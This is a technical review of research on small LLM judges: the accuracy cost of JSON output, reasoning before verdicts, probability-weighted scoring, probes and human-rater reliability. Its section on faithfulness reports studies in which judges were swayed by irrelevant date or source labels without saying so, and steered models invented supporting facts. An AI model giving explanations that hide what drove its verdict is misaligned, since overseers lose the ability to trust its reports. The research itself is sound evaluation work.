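| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that unreadable outputs were not the main cause of the drop in accuracy. That is clearly true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B the share of unreadable outputs is almost as large as the drop itself.

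On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as plain text and sometimes better. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved markedly at choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, probably because the format limited it to the permitted answers. A verdict is also a choice from a short list, so these results may be a better guide to how JSON affects judging than the math scores are.

Later work questioned how general the losses were. In 2024 dottxt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software, objected that the comparison was unfair. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used causal inference to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the instructions. GPT-4o's ordinary scores on eight reasoning tasks made structured output look helpful, harmful or neutral, but the causal analysis found no effect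 in 43 of 48 scenarios. The wording of the instructions played a part in three of the other five.

### How much the prompt costs and how much the decoder costs

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) is the most thorough test of where the loss comes from. It defines the tax as a model's performance in free-form text minus its performance in a required format. The study tested six open models and four closed ones with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The tasks were 500 competition math problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments.

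The design compares three conditions. In the baseline, the prompt contains only the task. In the second, the prompt also asks for a format, but the model can write any token. The third keeps that prompt and adds constrained decoding. The drop from the baseline to the second condition is the effect of asking for the format, and any further drop is the effect of enforcing it.

On the three reasoning tasks, asking the open models for a format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format. Adding examples or a full description of the format to the prompt didn't remove most of the loss.

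Ordinary masking applies only to the next token, so it can leave a model partway through a sentence it can't finish well. Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to correct this by weighting complete outputs instead of single tokens. But if the decoder accounts for only 1.6 points of the loss, even a perfect correction would leave most of it.

JSON lowers small models' accuracy more than the averages show. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to free-form text for the three smallest models whose names give their size.

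| Model | Method | Math | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | JSON requested | −11.9 | +0.3 | −6.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | JSON enforced | −22.8 | +5.1 | −4.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | JSON requested | −6.3 | −8.4 | −1.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | JSON enforced | −9.8 | −10.8 | −6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | JSON requested | −9.1 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | JSON enforced | −15.6 | −10.3 | −10.4 |

Across these nine comparisons, asking for JSON lowered scores by 6.5 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 3.0. SmolLM3-3B's gains in science mean little, because its free-form score was below the 25% expected from guessing.

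The likely mechanism is that models write less when they have to follow a format. The structured answer was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of the comparisons, and the median difference over all comparisons was 162 tokens. Answers that were right in free form most often became wrong when the format made them much shorter or much longer. About a quarter of the right answers became wrong, but the net loss was far smaller because many wrong answers became right. Because the models sampled their tokens at random, some answers would have changed on a second run even in the same format.

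Three of the four closed models scored no lower on average with structured output. When the prompt only asked for a format, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast each scored 2.5 points higher than in free-form text, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.2 points higher. Most of the gains for GPT-5.4 nano and Grok came from logic puzzles, where the template seems to have made the models work through the clues more carefully. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. All four are small models by their vendors' standards, but the results show that structured output doesn't always lower scores.

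Enforced XML still lowered GPT-5.4 nano's math score by 59 points, because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of solving the problem. It did fine with enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it for JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other formats.

### Why two studies disagree about the decoder

Nguyen and colleagues agree that the prompt causes most of the loss, but report that constrained decoding matches or beats unconstrained decoding when the prompt and format are the same. In one experiment, six small Qwen models solved a letter-joining task in free text, and a second model extracted the answers. Constraining the extracted answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Some of this gain came from specifying the form of a possible answer in the decoder. For a judge, the equivalent would be allowing only whole numbers from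 1 to 5.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study scores answers. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program can't extract it in the required format. Lee and colleagues accept a right answer inside broken JSON, so enforcing JSON can't raise their accuracy figures by repairing the format. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy under their scoring fell slightly.

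Deng, Kung and Peng (2025), in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math. The model scored 82.3% when they asked for plain text. When they asked for JSON without enforcing the format, 64.7% of its outputs had the right format and 51.8% counted as correct. Enforcing the format raised the share counted as correct to 75.7%, recovering most of the loss but not all of it.

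The strict count is the right measure for software that discards any verdict it can't read, and forcing JSON output will often help there. It helps less when the software can extract a verdict from badly formatted text.

### Letting the model answer first

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating the answer from its formatting. In two-pass generation, the model first answers in free text, without being told about a format. A second call then asks it to put that answer into the required format. This significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and significantly worsened only two. Qwen3-8B had lost an average of 8 points in math, 5 in science and 11 in logic across the four formats. With two passes, it lost 1 point in math and gained 7 in science and 1 in logic.

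The gains above the free-form score suggest that the second call did more than format the answer. Its prompt repeated the question, so the model could answer it again. A judge could likewise change its verdict in the second call, and developers should check how often that happens.

Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before it writes JSON also helped, improving 43 of the 72 combinations and worsening 11. For writing assignments in LaTeX, two passes recovered only part of the lost quality, and thinking first didn't reliably help.

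The second pass can be cheap. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the explanation has 150, and output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens. If the model is given only the explanation and a 50-token instruction in the second call, and writes a ten-token verdict, the call adds 15% to the cost. If the model has to reread the article and copy the whole explanation into JSON, the cost more than doubles. The shorter call also gives the model less opportunity to reconsider. Tam and colleagues found that converting a free-text answer in this way gave almost the same accuracy as the original text for most of their models.

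Deng and colleagues separate the two jobs within a single pass. The main model's prompt says nothing about the format. A small statistical model estimates the probability that the finished text will fit the format $\alpha$ if the next token is $x_t$, and the two models' probabilities combine as

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, P(\alpha \mid x_{\le t})^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ controls the strength of the steering. Ordinary masking blocks a token only when it breaks the format immediately, while this method also discourages tokens that would make the format hard to complete later. It gave the best math scores for all three models tested. It also needs a new statistical model for each language model, built from over a million sample texts, which is a lot of work for a format that a second call could handle.

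### What enforcement prevents

A parse failure occurs when a program can't find a verdict in the judge's output. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of answers and give its verdict as A, B or a tie in ordinary text. About 24% of Gemini's verdicts failed to parse, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no failures on the same task. After Ayyagari enforced a JSON schema with an explanation followed by a verdict, failures fell to nearly zero.

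The failures happened because the output hit its 4,096-token limit before reaching the verdict. An explanation of this kind of comparison normally takes a few hundred tokens. Ayyagari thinks the model was repeating itself in a loop, which can happen when it always picks the most likely next token. He had also set its thinking allowance to the minimum of 128 tokens, and he expects a normal allowance would have prevented most of the failures. The 24% failure rate is therefore a reason for caution about this configuration, but weak evidence of how often the judge usually fails.

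It isn't obvious why the schema helped. A loop inside the explanation field would still run to the token limit and leave the JSON unfinished, so the schema seems to have kept the model from entering the loop. In the full experiment, at least 99.8% of verdicts were valid for every judge and benchmark.

Parsing failures at this rate can matter far more than the format tax. If 24% of a judge's verdicts don't parse, and it agrees with people on 80% of the rest, it matches the human verdict in only 61% of all cases. A judge whose verdicts already parse 99.8% of the time has almost nothing to gain from forced JSON.

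Valid JSON can still contain the wrong verdict. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models extracted information from texts into JSON. The 8-billion-parameter Schematron-8B followed the schema in 98.7% of its outputs, but only 73.1% of the values were exactly right. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 99.3% and 79.8%. Some of these errors were harmless differences in wording, such as "United States" instead of "American". A wrong verdict would not be harmless, and software would accept it without warning.

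### Which small models can produce JSON

Biskupski and Kleber tested whether 37 general-purpose models could produce JSON without constrained decoding. Each model judged 15 answers for harm to a company's brand and had to return an explanation and a verdict. A model passed if at least 90% of its outputs contained valid JSON, even with other text around it.

Of the seven models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5-1.5B passed. The six that failed included versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM2 and DeepSeek-R1. Among the larger models, only a 3-billion-parameter version of Granite 3.1 failed. Few models of any size consistently returned JSON and nothing else, so software should be able to ignore any text around the JSON.

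The test was short and easy. If each model judged each answer once, it could fail at most one of the 15 and still pass. On a harder task, with long instructions and examples of attacks on AI systems, models with up to 32 billion parameters got the format right only 74–85% of the time. Even the large Gemini 1.5 Pro often left out closing brackets or put spaces in field names, and the researchers kept it only by making their software accept more formatting errors.

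GPT-4o-mini and two mid-sized open models also sometimes answered "somewhat_similar" when the only choices were "similar" and "not_similar". Constrained decoding would have forced them to pick one of the two. That would fix the parse failure but hide that the judge had rated the case as borderline, so adding a third label might be better.

With constrained decoding, even a very small model can usually produce valid JSON, but its verdict may still be bad. In the next stage, Biskupski and Kleber dropped every model of 8 billion parameters or fewer except Qwen2.5-7B, mostly because the models' verdicts didn't match the human labels closely enough.

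### Tests on judges

Most of the evidence that requiring a specific output format hurts performance comes from math, science and logic problems, which usually take a model more steps than judging a summary. Deng and colleagues tested the effect directly on judges by having three small models rate 1,600 summaries from SummEval on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The models wrote an analysis and then a score from 1 to 5, in either plain text or JSON. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human ratings.

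| Judge | Plain text requested | JSON requested | Plain text enforced | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.372 | 0.411 | 0.376 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.385 | 0.396 | 0.384 | 0.399 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.472 | 0.499 | 0.455 |

JSON improved agreement with people for two of the judges and reduced it for the third, which was the best of the three. Enforcing the format changed the correlation by 0.004 or less in every case except Qwen3-8B with JSON, where the correlation fell by 0.017. Parse failures can't explain the differences between plain text and JSON, because those differences remained when both formats were enforced and every output was readable.

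For all three judges, JSON had opposite effects on math accuracy and agreement with people. With both formats enforced, JSON lowered math accuracy by 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and raised it by 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B. With only three models and no confidence intervals, this pattern could be chance, but it is still a good reason to test a judge before assuming that JSON will cause the losses reported in *The Format Tax*.

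Judges that answer in JSON can agree closely with people on simple tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 240 judge set-ups, all of which answered in JSON, and the average Krippendorff's alpha between the sentiment judges and people was 0.96. Their study had no plain-text judges for comparison.

Research on judge models' internals suggests why the output format can change a verdict without making the judge worse at evaluating. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models that gave either a score from 1 to 5 or a label such as "yes" or "no". In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

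To find out where such differences arise, the researchers gave each model pairs of prompts with opposite correct ratings, copied internal signals from one run into the other, and measured how far the rating moved. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference. Many of the important components were the same for scores and labels, but others, mostly in the final layers, were specific to one format. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the model forms a judgment common to both formats, and that the fragile step is converting it into the requested kind of answer.

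This study changed the kind of verdict and didn't test JSON. A 3 out of 5 and a "No" can also be consistent, since the middle of a scale can fall on either side of a yes-or-no question. Still, the results fit the earlier example, in which the mask changed the verdict but not the judge's underlying assessment of the summaries.

### Whether training on the format removes the loss

A student trained on thousands of JSON explanations might not lose anything by writing JSON. It would give nearly all of its probability to permitted tokens, so $Z_t$ would be close to 1 and constrained decoding would rarely change its output. Newer closed models show no format tax, which is also encouraging. But Lee and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to training on structured output, other training or the models' size, and leave open whether training would help open models.

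Liu, Yu and colleagues found with their small judges that training on a format doesn't guarantee valid output. It can also make a judge less flexible. Biskupski and Kleber found that Prometheus 2, which its developers had trained to give scores, did worse on all but one of their datasets than Qwen2.5-7B, which had no such training. They think this was partly because they asked it for one of two labels instead of a score.

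If the teacher model has to write its explanations in JSON, it may reason less carefully, and the student would learn from the weaker explanations. Developers can avoid this risk by letting the teacher write freely and converting its text to JSON afterwards. To test whether using JSON also makes the student agree less with human raters, they could train one copy on the plain-text explanations and another on the same explanations in JSON, then compare both copies' verdicts with human labels on the same unseen summaries.

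## Reasoning in a separate block before the verdict

A judge can reason in free text and still return a verdict that software can parse by writing its reasoning between "think" tags, then only its verdict between "answer" tags. For the bridge story, the reasoning block might contain "The article has 7–2 and B has unanimous, so B is wrong there. A leaves out the cost. Is that worse? Probably not, since the vote is the main news." The answer block would contain just "A", and the program would ignore everything else.

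A dimension-level explanation is meant for a reader, so it should cover every dimension and make sense by itself, while a reasoning block only has to lead to a good verdict. The reasoning can skip the coherence dimension, check the vote count twice or change course halfway through. If users want an explanation, the judge can write one after the reasoning block, but by then it has usually reached a verdict.

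### How Flex-Judge learned to reason

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX-Judge*, taught judges to reason through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only about 1,000 examples.

Their teacher was JudgeLRM-7B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. It judged answers from a public dataset, and the team kept only the judgments whose scores matched the dataset's GPT-4o ratings. They also favored judgments with long reasoning, on the assumption that it indicates a harder question. JudgeLRM only compares pairs of answers on a 1-to-10 scale, so they rewrote its outputs to also include single scores and a 1-to-5 scale. The teacher was no larger than the student, and because both were built on the same language model, the student could easily learn from the teacher's text.

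Ko and colleagues trained one of the students, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on text alone and then tested it on image tasks, since the model also accepts images. Its correlation with human ratings on one benchmark rose from 0.165 to 0.332, and its accuracy on pairs (including ties) from 42.3% to 53.8%. Training on more text made the student worse at judging images, so the small dataset was an advantage here.

To test whether the order matters, the team trained another copy on the same texts with the answer before the reasoning. It reached a correlation of 0.290 and a pairwise accuracy of 52.1%. Most of the improvement in agreement with people therefore came from training on the judgments, and reasoning first added a little more. The order mattered much more on VL-RewardBench, which includes harder tasks such as spotting invented details in image descriptions. The original model scored 36.3 there, the answer-first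 copy 39.3 and the reasoning-first copy 48.6.

### Thinking and non-thinking judges

Some models can run with or without reasoning, so the two modes can be compared without any new training. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives accuracy first without reasoning, then with it.

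| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Math and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Reasoning added about 10 points at every judge size, averaged over the four categories. It also helped the 4-billion-parameter judge keep its verdict when the order was swapped, which it did in 91.3% of cases, up from 83.4%. Giving the same judge seven worked examples instead of letting it reason added only 4.5 points.

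Safety was the exception. A written rubric raised the 4-billion-parameter judge to 95.3% and the 1.7-billion-parameter judge to 84.5%, well above what reasoning achieved. Jayarao and colleagues explain that safety verdicts depend on a specific policy, and a judge can't work out a policy by thinking longer. (They write that the rubric helped at every size, but it lowered the smallest judge's accuracy.)

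For the largest of the three, reasoning required only 1.82 times as much computation on average, but the price can rise much more. With a 1,000-token prompt and a ten-token verdict, 1.82 times the computation allows roughly 830 tokens of reasoning. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, each judgment becomes about four times as expensive.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compared the same two modes in Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It found that larger judges gained less from reasoning because they were already more accurate without it.

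### More accurate but less repeatable

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 141 instructions, each with several requirements, such as "exactly two sentences". The judge had to decide whether an answer met each requirement. Human annotators labeled 555 of the 653 requirements "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial".

A judge that always said "yes" would be right 85% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, works better because it gives "partial" as much weight as "yes". The always-yes judge would have a macro-F1 of about 0.31. To measure repeatability, the team ran each judge five times with random sampling and counted the requirements on which its verdict changed at least once.

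| Judge | Macro-F1, without → with reasoning | Accuracy | Verdicts that changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.592 → 0.616 | 77.5% → 80.9% | 9.5% → 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 → 0.637 | 82.1% → 82.8% | 5.7% → 5.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.585 → 0.603 | 82.2% → 84.8% | 2.9% → 14.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.518 → 0.569 | 85.5% → 83.6% | 7.4% → 14.8% |

Reasoning raised macro-F1 for all four judges. The gains are small, and with only 33 "partial" labels a few verdicts can move the score noticeably, but the consistent direction is encouraging. Three of the judges also became less repeatable, probably because each run samples a different line of reasoning, which can lead to a different verdict on a borderline case. This isn't necessarily a bad trade, because averaging several runs reduces random errors but not errors the judge makes every time. The study tested its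 two small open models only without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would affect them the same way.

Structured reasoning can also replace one kind of error with another. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave judges claims with evidence both for and against, where the right verdict was "conflicting". The judges often chose a side anyway. Breaking the claim into parts before the verdict reduced this error for three of four judges, but it corrected only about half of the wrong verdicts, and the strongest judge offset most of its improvement by calling one-sided evidence "conflicting".

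### When less reasoning made no difference

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no benefit from extra reasoning in a different setting. Ten models judged whether 600 answers to very hard exam questions were correct, using low or medium reasoning effort. Changing the effort shifted accuracy by an average of 0.1 points. It shifted leniency, the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer, by 2.3 points. Neither effect was statistically significant.

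These judges were given the correct answer. The questions were hard, but checking an answer against a key is usually easy, and the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. The study compared less reasoning with more and did not test judges without reasoning. The labels used to score the judges came partly from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed on an item, their majority verdict became the label, and a person decided only the other 47 items. An error that nearly all the judges shared would therefore count as correct at either level of reasoning effort.

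On those 47 ambiguous items, changing the reasoning effort altered 13.5% of verdicts but shifted accuracy by only 0.3 points. The extra reasoning seems to have corrected about as many verdicts as it made wrong. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend low effort as a default, which makes sense for checking answers against a key.

Jayarao and colleagues found that reasoning helped most when a judge had to work something out, such as whether a proof holds or which of two polished answers doesn't address the question. Their judges were also much smaller and had no answer key. Judging a news summary probably falls between these two cases. Comparing "unanimous" with "7–2" takes one step, but noticing that Summary A leaves out the shopkeepers' objections requires checking the whole article. A developer could test a small judge with and without reasoning on a few hundred human-rated summaries before paying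 for reasoning on every item.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also found that the effect of written explanations depends on the judge. Without them, weaker models became much less consistent on difficult comparisons, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved. The test measured the consistency of each judge's verdicts, not their agreement with human labels.

### Reading a score from token probabilities

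When a judge writes "4", it has also assigned probabilities to 1, 2, 3 and 5. The written score discards them. A probability-weighted score uses them all:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of the score $k$, rescaled so that the five probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a judge scores the two summaries of the bridge story without writing any reasoning first:

| Score | Probability for Summary A | Probability for Summary B |
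|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The most likely score is 4 for both summaries, so the written scores tie. Weighting each possible score by its probability gives 3.46 for Summary A and 3.25 for Summary B, which puts A ahead. Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities.

Written reasoning changes them. Let $e$ be one of the explanations the judge might write. The judge's overall probability of giving score $k$ is

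$$p(k \mid x) = \sum_e p(e \mid x)\, p(k \mid x, e).$$

Suppose 60% of a judge's possible explanations mention the wrong vote count and lead to a score of 3 for Summary B. The other 40% omit the error and lead to a 5, so the average score is 3.8. Once the judge has written one explanation, it assigns nearly all the probability to either 3 or 5, so the weighted score is no more informative than the written one. Sampling several explanations and averaging their scores approximates the 3.8 but takes several times as much compute.

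Wang and colleagues measured this sharpening in their study of judgment distributions. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of Llama-3.1-8B's scores on RewardBench was 0.101 without an explanation and 0.060 with a brief one. For GPT-4o, it fell from 0.103 to 0.039.

Narrower distributions would be fine if the reasoning had made the scores more accurate, but often it hadn't. When the judges gave scores and the team used the weighted average, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. For Llama-3.1-8B scoring one answer at a time, accuracy on RewardBench was:

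| Score used | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Weighted average | 72.7% | 79.3% |

The small judges did need explanations when choosing the better of two answers. Without them, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6%, even with averaging. This fits the Qwen3 results, which also came from choosing between two answers. The Qwen3 models also had extensive training in reasoning, while Wang and colleagues only prompted older models for a brief explanation.

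The results for single scores are harder to reconcile with those for SFR-Judge, whose correlation with the target scores fell when it skipped its explanation. Training on explanations can't fully explain the difference, because Prometheus-2-7B was also trained on them and still scored single answers better without writing one. The best choice seems to depend on the judge, and both versions are easy to test.

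### Fitting human scores to the judge's text

Another approach keeps the written reasoning but doesn't rely on the judge's own number. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, left the judge unchanged and trained a small regression model to predict the human score from its output:

$$\hat{s} = \theta^{\top}\phi(e) + w b + c.$$

Here $b$ is the judge's score and $\phi(e)$ is an embedding of its explanation (a list of numbers that represents the text). The regression estimates $\theta$, $w$ and $c$ from human ratings. This resembles Exp-Eval's separate rater, but the rater is a simple formula and the explanations never change.

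The table shows results for two judges with 7–8 billion parameters on human-rated Reddit summaries, after training on 859 ratings. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the judge's score and the human score on a seven-point scale.

| Judge | Mean squared error, before → after | Spearman's rho, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 6.35 → 2.63 | 0.315 → 0.292 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.70 → 2.70 | 0.212 → 0.176 |

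The error fell sharply, but the ranking of the summaries got slightly worse, so most of the improvement must have come from correcting the general level of the scores. With errors and correlations like these, giving every summary the average human score would have produced an error of no more than about 2.9, though identical scores would be useless for choosing between summaries. On a second human-rated dataset, HelpSteer2, the regression improved both the error and the ranking, and Prometheus's rho rose from 0.152 to 0.244.

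Fine-tuning Prometheus on the same ratings gave a higher rho on both datasets (0.330 and 0.300), so it is the better option if rank order matters. The regression takes about a tenth of the training time or less, and it reduced the error even with 86 ratings. It suits a team that has a few dozen human scores and needs the judge's scores to roughly match them in value.

### Reading the judge's internal states

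Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, or probe, on judges' internal activations and human labels, without using the judges' written output. The probe was right 85% of the time, compared with 46% for the judges' own verdicts, on an adversarial benchmark that makes the worse answer look better, often by making it longer. Always picking the shorter answer would be right 80% of the time, so the probe could have learned little more than length. When the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 69%, compared with 51% for a control trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain information about quality that the verdicts don't reflect, but much less than one would infer from the 85% accuracy.

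On more ordinary comparisons, the probe gained little over running the judge in both orders and averaging. It scored 75.6% versus 69.7% on MT-Bench and 54.8% versus 54.5% on JudgeBench, and did slightly worse on one set of human preferences. Across eight benchmarks, the probe's gain over a single verdict was largest where length alone predicted the human label well. The probe had no advantage when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, so it would probably add little to a judge that scores each dimension of a summary separately.

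Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the activations while the models ran. In a typical network, an edit a little over halfway through could change the verdict, although the verdict only became readable about nine tenths of the way through. They claim that the activations contain information about quality and that changing the activations changes the verdict, but not that the judge used that information to decide.

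### Whether the written reasons caused the verdict

A written reason is faithful if it describes what led to the verdict. A reason can be true without being faithful. For example, a judge might correctly point out that Summary B gives the wrong vote count, but it would have rejected Summary B anyway because of its position.

One way to test whether a judge's reasoning reveals what influenced its verdict is to add something irrelevant that changes the verdict and see whether the judge mentions it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, labeled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. Six judges compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts. On the factual explanations, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, but never mentioned the date. Claude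 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the creative texts, and it never mentioned the date either. Qwen3-235B mentioned dates in 57% of its reasons for the factual pairs, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

A date can be a fair reason to prefer one factual explanation over another, since scientific knowledge changes, but it is a weaker reason when judging fiction. A more important limitation is that the judges returned JSON with the chosen answer before the reason. If they wrote the fields in that order, the reason came too late to influence the verdict. The study is good evidence against trusting explanations written after the verdict, but it provides little evidence about reasoning blocks.

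Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran a similar test on summaries and labelled each one, correctly or incorrectly, as written by a language model or an older system. They also checked whether the explanation moved towards the label when the verdict stayed the same, and found that both verdicts and explanations often followed the labels. In their remedy, the judge first writes notes on each dimension with quotations from the source, and can't revise them afterwards. It then scores each summary using only those notes and ranks the summaries by score.

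This made judges considerably less sensitive to the labels. It should also make their reasons easier to check, because every score has to come from a note. But if a label influences the notes, fixing the notes in place preserves that influence, so hiding the labels is safer when possible.

A model that writes its reasoning before its verdict may still have chosen the verdict first. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) could predict general-purpose models' final answers from their activations before the models had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward another answer made the models change their answers, and some then invented facts to support the new one. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' activations before the verdict helped predict whether the verdict would change when the two answers swapped places. That study does not establish that the activations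 cause the change.

The reasoning text still affects the answer, at least for some models. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning blocks of three open models and let them continue. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models didn't acknowledge them. These findings are compatible, because a model can lean towards an answer from the start and still change it in response to what it writes.

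Flex-Judge's reversed copy shows that writing the reasoning first can improve verdicts on average, but it doesn't show which reasons affected a particular verdict. A developer could test a reason by deleting every mention of it from the block and letting the judge finish. If the judge still picks Summary A without the vote count in its reasoning, the verdict didn't depend on writing that reason down. The wrong count may still have influenced the verdict, because both summaries remain in the judge's input.

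## Which humans the judge agrees with

A judge's agreement with humans depends on which people gave the labels and how often they agreed with each other. In MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons between AI answers, two experts judged each pair. Jha found in *Whose Gold?* (2026) that they disagreed 50.1% of the time, so no judge can match both experts on about half the pairs.

### Reliability and the ceiling on correlation

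A panel's reliability is the share of the variation in its average scores that comes from something the raters have in common. The rest is noise, such as one rater's carelessness, and would change if similar people rated the same items. The correlation between two raters' scores is a simple estimate of the reliability of one rater, $R_1$. Averaging the scores of $k$ raters cancels some of the noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

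$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimates $R_1$ at 0.559 for the experts who rated coherence in SummEval, the standard set of human-rated summaries. With three experts,

$$R_3 = \frac{3 \times 0.559}{1 + 2 \times 0.559} = 0.792.$$

A judge that reproduced everything the experts' ratings had in common still could not predict the noise in their average. Its correlation with that average would be about $\sqrt{0.792}$, or 0.89. This is the highest correlation a judge can be expected to reach, and 0.57 is well below it. If the reliability of a single rater were only 0.2, the highest expected correlation with the average of three raters would be 0.65, and 0.57 would be close to it.

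The formulas assume that the raters' errors are independent. SummEval's experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's first scores before the second round. Their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. The crowdworkers, who rated once and anonymously, had an alpha of 0.49. Some of the increase may come from corrected mistakes and some from conformity, which raises the estimated ceiling without making the scores easier for a judge to predict.

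### Experts and crowdworkers on the same summaries

SummEval has 1,600 summaries, written by 16 systems for 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Narayanan compared both panels' scores with those of Qwen2.5 models, which gave probability-weighted scores without writing explanations. The table shows correlations for the largest model (32 billion parameters) and for the human raters.

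| Dimension | Judge with experts | Judge with crowd | Experts with crowd | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge looks reasonably good when tested against the experts' ratings but useless when tested against the crowdworkers'. The 95% interval for the difference in agreement excludes zero on all four dimensions.

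From the smallest judge (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05. Noise in the crowd's ratings can't explain this gap, because each crowdworker's scores predicted the others' well. A weak judge can't explain it either, because a larger judge didn't help and the experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did.

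Narayanan also ruled out two simpler explanations. The crowd's scores had almost no correlation with summary length. The crowdworkers showed a mild halo effect, but their overall scores correlated at only 0.07 with the experts' overall scores, so they weren't just rating general quality on all four dimensions.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found much the same with two other judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. The alpha between crowdworkers and experts was 0.02 on coherence and 0.06 on relevance, and both judges were far closer to the experts on every dimension except fluency. The study seems to use the same ratings, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for other human raters.

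### How two reliable panels can measure different things

Reliability measures all agreement among raters, even when it reflects something that doesn't matter to the user. Suppose five people find the article about the bridge dull and give every summary of it a 2, then give every summary of a livelier article a 4. They agree perfectly, but their scores don't show whether Summary A is better than Summary B.

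Correcting for noise doesn't explain why the judge agrees with the experts on coherence but hardly at all with the crowd. The crowd's average scores had a reliability of about 0.83, slightly above the experts' 0.79 on coherence. Dividing the judge's coherence correlations by the highest correlation each panel's noise allows still gives 0.64 for the experts and 0.03 for the crowd.

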